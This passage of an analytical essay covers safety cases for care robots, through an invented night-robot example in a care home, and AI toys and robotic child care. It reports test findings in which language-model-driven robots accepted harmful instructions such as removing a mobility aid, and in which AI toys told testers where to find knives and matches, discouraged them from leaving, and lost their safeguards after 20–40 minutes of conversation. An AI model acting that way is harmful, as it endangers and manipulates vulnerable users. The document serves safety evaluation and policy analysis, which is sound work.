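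The rest of the example is invented. A home has 20 residents and two night carers. One resident, an 82-year-old woman with early dementia, can still decide for herself whether to have the robot and has agreed to it. Until now a carer has opened her door every hour, often waking her. The robot stands in a corner of her room and alerts the carers if she is on the floor or has been out of bed for a long time.

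The top claim is that replacing the hourly checks with the robot between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., with two carers on duty, keeps her at least as safe as before and leaves her no worse off in other ways that matter to her.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Help comes in time | Actors stage falls in her room in the dark, including slow slides off the bed. Staff record how long a carer takes to arrive. | The robot can stop working without anybody noticing. |
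| Her nights are no worse | The home compares her sleep and her trips out of bed before and after. Someone asks her every week whether she still wants the robot. | She has stopped getting up for tea because she thinks the robot will report her. |
| The home keeps enough staff | The owner signs a minimum staffing level. Someone outside the home sees the rotas and response times each month. | The owner cuts the night shift to one carer because the robot is there. |

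The subclaim about help is a matter of ordinary safety engineering, but it has to account for silent failures. On a quiet night, staff can't tell a broken robot from a working one, because neither sends an alert. When a carer misses an hourly check, there is a gap in the log. The robot could send a test signal every ten minutes, and the carers could go back to hourly checks whenever the signals stop.

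The subclaim about her nights is easier to misread. Fewer trips out of bed could look like good news when she is afraid to move. The home would have to ask her why she is staying in bed. If she can't explain, it could take the robot out for a week and see whether she starts making tea again.

The subclaim about staff could easily be the one that fails, however well the robot works. Suppose every resident gets a robot, and the robots raise 30 alarms a night in total, most of them false. If each alarm takes a carer 10 minutes, the alarms take up 300 minutes of a 540-minute shift. With two carers sharing the work, each is busy for 150 minutes, or 28% of the night. If they are busy independently of each other, both are busy about 8% of the time (0.28 × 0.28), so at least one is free 92% of the time. A single carer would be free only 44% of the time.

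Suppose also that the robot detects 95% of falls, that a free carer always arrives within five minutes and that a busy one never does. The chance that the woman gets help within five minutes is then

two carers: 0.95 × 0.92 = 87%

one carer: 0.95 × 0.44 = 42%

The robot is equally good in both cases, and a test of the robot alone would give the same result.

The owner can rightly reply that one carer with robots is five times as likely to find the woman within five minutes of a fall as two carers without them. Under the old system, a carer found her that quickly only if she fell in the five minutes before an hourly check, which is 5 minutes in every 60, or about 8% of the time. But a carer who opened the door every hour could also notice that a resident was feverish, or lying awake and frightened. The robots detect neither, and a lone carer who spends more than half the night on alarms has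 little time to sit with anyone.

The existing safety case stops applying as soon as the second carer leaves. The owner might still be able to justify a smaller night shift, but would need a new safety case with evidence about fever and fear as well as falls. Dropping the carer saves a salary, so this misuse is foreseeable and the maker should plan for it from the start. For example, the robot could send its response times to the residents' families.

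### Robots that a language model controls

A robot that uses a language model to decide what it says and does needs a longer list of hazards than the night robot, which has only a few fixed responses. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Hundt and colleagues (2025) tested several language models on decisions a robot might have to make. In some tests, they described people by characteristics such as disability, religion or nationality and asked the models to decide, for instance, the robot's facial expression or how close it should come. Some responses labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. In other tests, models accepted harmful instructions, such as taking away someone's mobility aid.

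These tests examined what models wrote, not how robots behaved around disabled people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often current models would make the same mistakes. But taking away a mobility aid is a good example of a hazard that a list of collisions and battery fires would miss. If a woman can't walk without her frame, a robot that removes it while tidying the room confines her, even though there is no collision.

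A language model also makes a safety case go out of date faster. If the maker replaces the model in March, the tests from February were run on what is in effect a different robot. The regulators' workshop offered a partial answer, which is to show that the safety system works independently of the AI. A robot whose arm physically can't lift a walking frame won't take it away, whatever the model's output. It is much harder to build a similar barrier to stop the robot from telling a resident that she seems lonely.

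### What the law adds

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An AI companion that persuaded a confused widower to spend his savings on it could well be illegal. A robot that failed to notice him lying on the floor at night would not break this rule, because it hadn't distorted his behaviour.

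The EU's new machinery rules, Regulation 2023/1230, apply from 20 January 2027. They require makers to address the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause, as well as the danger of physical contact. The 2024 ISO draft includes an annex on how the standard relates to these rules. Once the EU formally recognises a standard, makers that follow it can generally presume they have met the legal requirements it covers. Many makers will therefore do little more than the standard requires, so the single page on mental stress is rather important.

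China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to help older users name an emergency contact, and to notify that contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. It would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives, such as a companion with a son's voice. Providers should check the final wording before relying on either provision.

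Neither the EU provisions nor the two in the Chinese draft set a minimum number of carers for a home that uses robots at night. That is up to the home's regulator, and an inspector who checks the robot's certificate should also check the staff rota.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to sell or use the machine. They are likely to look for evidence that it is safe and stop when they have enough. The engineer Nancy Leveson has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this kind of confirmation bias.

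The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. A manager whose robots have worked nights for a year without incident could easily make the same assumption.

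Leveson's remedy is for engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. Another approach, eliminative argumentation, bases confidence in a claim only on the doubts that evidence has ruled out. For the night robot, the staged falls would support a claim only by removing a particular doubt, such as whether the sensor works in the dark. This is an improvement, but a company could still record ten easy doubts, rule them all out and never mention the rota. Independent critics can help catch such omissions. Burr and Leslie mention auditors and red teams, whose job is to find faults.

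An outside critic of the night robot would struggle to get the most important evidence, because the woman may forget by breakfast what frightened her at three in the morning. The critic would have to spend some nights in the home and talk to the carers who answer the alarms. The carers could also write down whatever the robot misses. These notes should go to somebody outside the home, because the carers' manager chose the robot and decides their shifts.

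## What a safety case for autonomous child care would have to show

The care home's night robot only had to fetch a carer, because there was always one in the building. If parents go out to dinner and leave a robot alone with their three-year-old, it has nobody to fetch, so its safety case would have to show that it can do what the carer would have done.

Sole care is the most demanding of four uses, and a machine fit for one use may be useless or dangerous in another.

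| Use | What the machine must detect | What it must do | What an adult still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational toy | Unsuitable topics, distress, and a child who wants to stop | Decline to answer, suggest asking a grown-up, and let her go | Everything that keeps the child safe |
| Monitor that alerts a parent | Crying, a fall, an open door, and its own faults | Alert the parent within seconds | Comes and deals with the problem |
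| An hour's supervision, with an adult in the house | All of that, plus danger in the making, such as a chair under a window | Distract the child or call her away, and fetch the adult | Restrains, comforts and gives first aid |
| Sole care | Whatever a good babysitter would notice, including illness | Feed, comfort, restrain, give first aid, get her out of a fire, and deal with callers | Comes home when the robot calls |

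The uses differ mainly in how soon an adult can take over. A toddler who is choking needs help within a few minutes. Her mother can reach her in 20 seconds from the next room but might take 20 minutes from a restaurant. If her mother is in the next room, the machine only has to detect the choking and sound a loud alarm, but if she is at the restaurant, it has to clear the child's airway itself.

When an adult is home, the machine can also safely refer the child to them if it doesn't know how to respond. WSB-TV's "Would you like to learn how matches work?" describes a risky question to which a Miko Mini, a small robot for children, replied that an adult could explain it better. That is a good answer if an adult is there to ask, but a robot with sole care of a child can't rely on it. A laundry robot that is unsure what to do can stop and wait, but if a robot with sole care of a toddler stops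 or switches off, she is left unsupervised.

An hour's supervision is much easier, but its safety depends partly on the adult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a father who is cooking checks on his daughter every 5 minutes, but only every 20 minutes once he has a robot that notices 75% of dangers. He used to catch every danger that takes five minutes to cause an injury. Now he catches only a quarter of those the robot misses, so about 19% of such dangers injure her (0.25 × 0.75). The robot does help with dangers that take only two minutes. He used to miss 60% of these, and he and the robot together miss 22.5%. A test of the robot alone would show neither effect, so the safety case needs a record of how often the adult checks on the child.

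### What the toy tests found

The closest evidence about real products concerns the easiest of the four uses. US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys before Christmas each year. Its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) warned of disturbing conversations with AI toys. An extract in FlowingData (2025) describes one toy that discussed sexual topics at length and introduced ideas the testers hadn't raised. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. None of the toys let parents limit how long a child played, according to a passage quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*.

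PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. The table draws on the accounts in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* and KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*.

| Toy | Main findings |
|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and steps for lighting a match |
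| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and directions to bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Generally avoided adult topics, but suggested where to find dangerous objects |
| Ropet Kamomo | Took photographs unexpectedly, even in a mode that should prevent it |
| Curio Grok | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off unsuitable conversations, even long ones |
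| Miko 3 | No longer clingy when the user leaves, and parents can turn off its chatbot |

The toys' answers about dangerous household objects are probably a greater danger than their sexual content, although the sexual content is the most shocking result. CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* reports that all seven toys gave some information about where to find such objects. Small children ask where things are, and one might go and look for the object if no parent is there to correct the answer. The sexual content came up only after extended questioning by adult testers, and few three-year-olds ask about such things.

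The timing of the failures also matters in longer use. R.J. Cross of PIRG told KERO that the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both toys would therefore have passed a short test but failed within an hour of supervising a child. Turning the panda off and on didn't restore its safeguards, and it could resume a conversation a month later, so a four-year-old could be exposed to unsafe behavior that her teenage brother had prompted earlier.

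The same toy can also give different answers to nearly the same question. When a WSB-TV producer asked the Alilo bunny where the matches were, it refused to help. On another occasion, it told a reporter to look in a kitchen drawer near the stove. If a toy gives a dangerous answer one time in 20, a tester who asks five times has a 77% chance of seeing no dangerous answers (0.95⁵).

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested three AI toys in January and judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children (Klein 2026, *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*). The testers posed as children and asked, for instance, about a good place to jump from, so the figure may well be lower in ordinary play. In November its Youth AI Safety Institute published tests of five more toys. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* reports that these too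 could give unsuitable answers and interact in ways that might undermine a child's relationships with family and friends. Common Sense advises parents to avoid AI companion toys for children aged five and under.

None of these tests measured the effects on children. They show that outside pressure can improve a product, since Kumma and Miko 3 both did better after PIRG criticised them. But Alilo told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a rigorous review, and its bunny failed again the next year. Products therefore need to be tested again even when the maker has announced a fix.

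### Five claims for sole care

Parents may ask a babysitter for references, but they don't ask for a safety case. The law often adds requirements for people who look after children professionally, such as a criminal-record check. In England, a nursery must have at least one member of staff for every three children under two. Such rules are written on the assumption that the carer is an adult who can tell a frightened cry from a hungry one and knows without being told that babies put coins in their mouths. A robot could satisfy the same rules without either ability, so its maker would have to justify much that a nursery never has to prove.

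For sole care, the maker would need to support at least these claims:

1. **Injury.** The child is no more likely to be seriously hurt than with an acceptable human carer, and she still gets to run and climb.
2. **Emergencies.** The robot can deal with choking, fire, sudden illness and its own breakdown until an adult arrives.
3. **Abuse and intrusion.** Nobody can use the robot to harm her, spy on her or get into the house.
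4. **Emotional harm.** The robot doesn't frighten her, shame her or make her feel responsible for its feelings.
5. **Development.** Months or years of its care don't leave her worse at trusting people, talking, calming herself down or making up her own mind.

Collision tests with a child-sized dummy would cover only part of the safety case's claim about injury. Hazards elsewhere in the home are a bigger problem, because the maker doesn't know, for example, whether there is a pond in the garden.

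Emergencies are the easiest of the five to test, since researchers can stage a fire or a choking fit without a child. The safety case would have to deal separately with the robot itself breaking down. The care home's robot could send its test signals to the carers on duty. In a family's house, a neighbour or someone else living close by would have to do part of a babysitter's job, receiving the signals all evening and coming round if they stopped.

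A robot may have one real advantage over a human carer in avoiding abuse, because it cannot lose its temper with a baby who has cried for two hours. But somebody with remote access to it could speak to the child or watch her undress, and a single security flaw might let them into thousands of homes at once. The toy tests are discouraging here, because the Ropet took unexpected photographs. Daily Voice also mentions toys on sale that could copy a relative's voice. A stranger who could make a robot speak like the child's mother could ask the child to unlock the door. The equivalent of a criminal-record check would have to cover everyone at the maker and its suppliers who can access the robot's camera or microphone.

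The evidence on emotional harm so far is about what machines say, as when the toys discouraged testers from leaving. Existing safeguards mostly assume an older user. Since November 2025, for example, New York has required AI companions to tell users every three hours that they aren't talking to a human (EIN Presswire, *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*). A two-year-old won't understand that reminder, though a teenager might benefit from it.

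Nobody has direct evidence on the claim about development, only the analogies with Romanian institutions and with monkeys raised by cloth mothers.

### How many hours without an accident

A maker might try to support the claim about injury with its record, for example by pointing out that its robots had minded children for 10,000 hours without a serious accident. Suppose such accidents happen at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*). The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−*rN*) = 0.05 gives *rN* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

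upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*N*.

After 10,000 hours without a serious accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 hours. At that rate, a child who spent 2,000 hours a year with the robot might have a serious accident about every 20 months. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, the maker would need 3 million hours without an accident, or about 342 years of continuous operation. If one accident occurred, the maker would need 4.74 million hours in total, or about 541 years.

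A single robot could never reach 3 million hours, but a thousand robots working eight hours a day would do so in 375 days. Meanwhile, a thousand children would be in the care of a machine that nobody had yet shown to be safe. If the true rate were ten serious accidents per million hours, about 30 would happen before the count was complete, unless the maker stopped sooner.

Whether one serious accident per million hours is good enough depends on what counts as serious. Over four years of care at 2,000 hours a year, a child would have a 1 in 125 chance of such an accident. Many parents would accept that risk of a broken arm, but the same risk of death would be appalling.

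The obvious comparison is the death rate in human care. Researchers calculate it by dividing deaths by hours of care, separately for each age and setting, since a nursery with six staff is very different from one carer in a private house. In a hypothetical country, a million children each spend 2,000 hours a year in paid care, and 20 of them die in accidents during that care, which is one death per 100 million hours. To show from its record alone that a robot was at least as safe, its maker would need 300 million hours without a death, or about 34,000 years.

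The hours also have to resemble the use in question. A million hours of naps would say very little about bath time.

Software updates make a low injury rate harder to demonstrate. If the maker replaces the robot's AI model every 90 days, a fleet of a thousand robots collects only 720,000 hours on each version, so even with no injuries, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 4 per million hours. The maker could carry over more of the record if it kept the parts that prevent injuries separate from the model and left them unchanged.

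Staged emergencies provide evidence much faster and put no child at risk. The same rule applies to them, so if a robot handles 300 without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 3/300, or 1%. If real emergencies come up once in 10,000 hours, the robot would then fail less than once per million hours (0.01 × 1/10,000). Showing this through ordinary operation would take 3 million hours without a failure.

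This works only if the staged emergencies resemble real ones, in the same proportions, and somebody knows how often the real ones happen. It can't show how a robot would handle an emergency that nobody thought to stage. A robot might rescue a dummy from a smoky bedroom every time but fail with a real child who hides under the bed because the alarm frightens her. Staged tests would still be a quick way to eliminate bad robots, since most should fail long before the three-hundredth test.

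### The bans on companion toys

Two American states have banned AI companion toys for a few years. The Straits Times' *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* reports that California's governor signed its ban on 10 September 2026. New York's governor signed its ban on 24 November, and Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years over child safety* (2026) gives the date it takes effect.

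| | California (Senate Bill 867) | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Five years from 22 February 2027 |
| Toys covered | Toys for children under 16 | Toys for children aged 12 and under |
| Banned feature | A chatbot that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions | Software designed to mimic an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering conversations and asking about feelings |

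Both laws target the relationship between child and toy, and address dangerous advice only indirectly. National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety*, which quotes the Californian text, says that content filters, parental controls, time limits or a passed safety test wouldn't make a covered toy legal. Yet a toy that forgets each conversation might fall outside the definition, however bad its advice is. KERO reports that the panda was the only one of PIRG's seven toys with a longer-term memory. The maker of the Alilo bunny, which tells children where to find bleach, could therefore argue that its toy can't sustain a relationship and keep selling it. That argument looks weaker in New York, where memory is only one example of the banned behaviour.

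California defines a toy as a physical product for use in play, and this definition leaves the law's most important gap for child care. A company that sold and advertised a robot for supervising children could argue that the robot wasn't a toy. If that argument succeeded, the law would allow the robot to look after a child alone, even though it forbids a talking toy panda. Another Californian law from the same package requires parental controls and risk assessments for chatbot programs. Those requirements might cover the robot's conversation, but meeting them wouldn't show that it could get a child out of a fire.

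The bans also apply to making and selling toys, so they won't remove the ones children already have. Shops in New York could keep selling them over Christmas 2026. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's acted sooner, removing listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to KERO. More than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys until independent tests show they are safe. In December, Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reported that consumer advocates were calling on states to ban them.

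The Toy Association, the US industry group, opposes moratoriums on AI toys and wants researchers to study the toys' safety instead. It has also written guidelines for manufacturers. Toy companies say the products can give children personalised help with learning (KTVU, *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*). PIRG partly agrees, and its report cites research in which chatbots helped children with language and reading (The National, 2025).

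There is a good case for studying the toys, but it would be more persuasive if the companies had done the studies before selling them. Research can also continue under a ban. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote California's bill, says in EIN Presswire's *California State Senate Passes Bill to Keep Kids Safe* that the pause is meant to allow time to write proper rules. But a maker with excellent evidence still can't sell a covered toy in California until the ban ends, so it has less reason to pay for that evidence. If nobody else pays for it, legislators will have learned little by the time the bans expire.

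Common Sense's institute could do some of the work. Duffy (2026) reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that it has a budget of $20 million a year and backers including the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic. Common Sense says that its funders have no say in the research. The institute should still publish its prompts and scoring so that people who distrust its funding from AI companies can repeat the tests.

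### Harm that appears too late

Cross, of PIRG, told Daily Voice that nobody will know all the long-term effects of AI companions for young children until the first generation raised with them has grown up. This is a serious objection to any safety case for child care. If a robot impairs a toddler's ability to trust people, the damage may not show until she is at school or has a partner, and by then thousands of other children will have had the same robot. A trial long enough to detect the harm would inflict it on the children in it. Padilla says children must not become experimental subjects for new products.

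But selling the product without a trial exposes children to the same risk, and nobody keeps a record. PIRG itself says that AI toys resemble an experiment on children with minimal oversight. A proper trial would at least have a comparison group and somebody with the power to stop it. Researchers could also start with almost no risk and go further only if nothing went wrong:

1. Actors and dummies stage emergencies in a furnished flat, with no child present.
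2. A human carer looks after a child as usual. The robot only records what it would have done, and specialists compare this with what the carer did.
3. The robot plays with the child for 20 minutes while the carer sits in the room.
4. The robot supervises for an hour while the carer is next door, watching on a camera.

The second stage is especially useful because it would expose many of the robot's mistakes without letting it act on them. At the later stages, researchers could look for early signs of trouble by checking whether the child still goes to her father when she is hurt, whether she talks as much as before, and how upset she gets when the robot leaves. Half of the families could get the robot straight away and the other half six months later, so that researchers could compare children's progress with and without it.

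Trials like this could supply most of what the first three uses need. They would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in vocabulary, for example, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

children in each group. Even then, they could easily miss a rare harm. If none of the 392 children with a robot had a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3/392, or about one child in 130.

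The staged approach can't establish that sole care is safe, though, because evidence about an hour a day with a parent next door doesn't show how ten hours a day without one would affect a child. The only direct way to find out is to leave small children alone with robots for long periods, and no ethics committee should agree to that while human carers are available. By the end of a five-year study, the robot tested would also no longer be on sale. A convincing safety case for the regular sole care of children under five therefore looks out of reach for now, even if the robot handles choking and fires well. One evening's babysitting for a healthy ten-year-old needs much less evidence about development, and staged tests could provide most of the other evidence.

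### Which carer to compare it with

All of these claims need a standard of comparison. The answer is too easy if the robot is compared with no carer at all, as its maker would like, or with an excellent one, as a critic would probably prefer.

An excellent carer is an unfair standard because most children don't have one. The average carer sounds more reasonable, but for rare disasters the average can mislead badly. Suppose that out of 1,000 carers, 990 have a serious accident once in 10 million hours, and the other 10, who drink or lose their temper, have 30 accidents per million hours. The average is then

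(990 × 0.1 + 10 × 30) / 1,000 ≈ 0.4 per million hours.

A robot that matched this average would be four times as dangerous as 99% of the carers. If it replaced carers at random, the number of accidents would stay the same. If it replaced only the ten bad ones, the number would fall by about three quarters. But parents who can afford an expensive robot can probably afford a good nanny, and using the robot instead would increase accidents in their homes. The robot's injury rate should therefore have to match that of an ordinary competent carer, one of the 990.

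For some lesser uses, the right comparison is with no carer. While a father cooks, the realistic alternative to a robot is often that his child plays alone in the next room. The robot then only has to make her safer than she would be with nobody watching, after accounting for her father checking on her less often because the robot is there.

A harder case is a single mother whose babysitter cancels an hour before her night shift. She may have to choose between leaving her son with a robot, leaving him alone, and losing her job. The robot could be her best option that night. But if regulators approved robots for sole care because they are better than leaving a child alone, almost any machine with a smoke alarm and a phone connection would qualify. Her employer might also stop accepting a cancelled babysitter as a reason to miss a shift.
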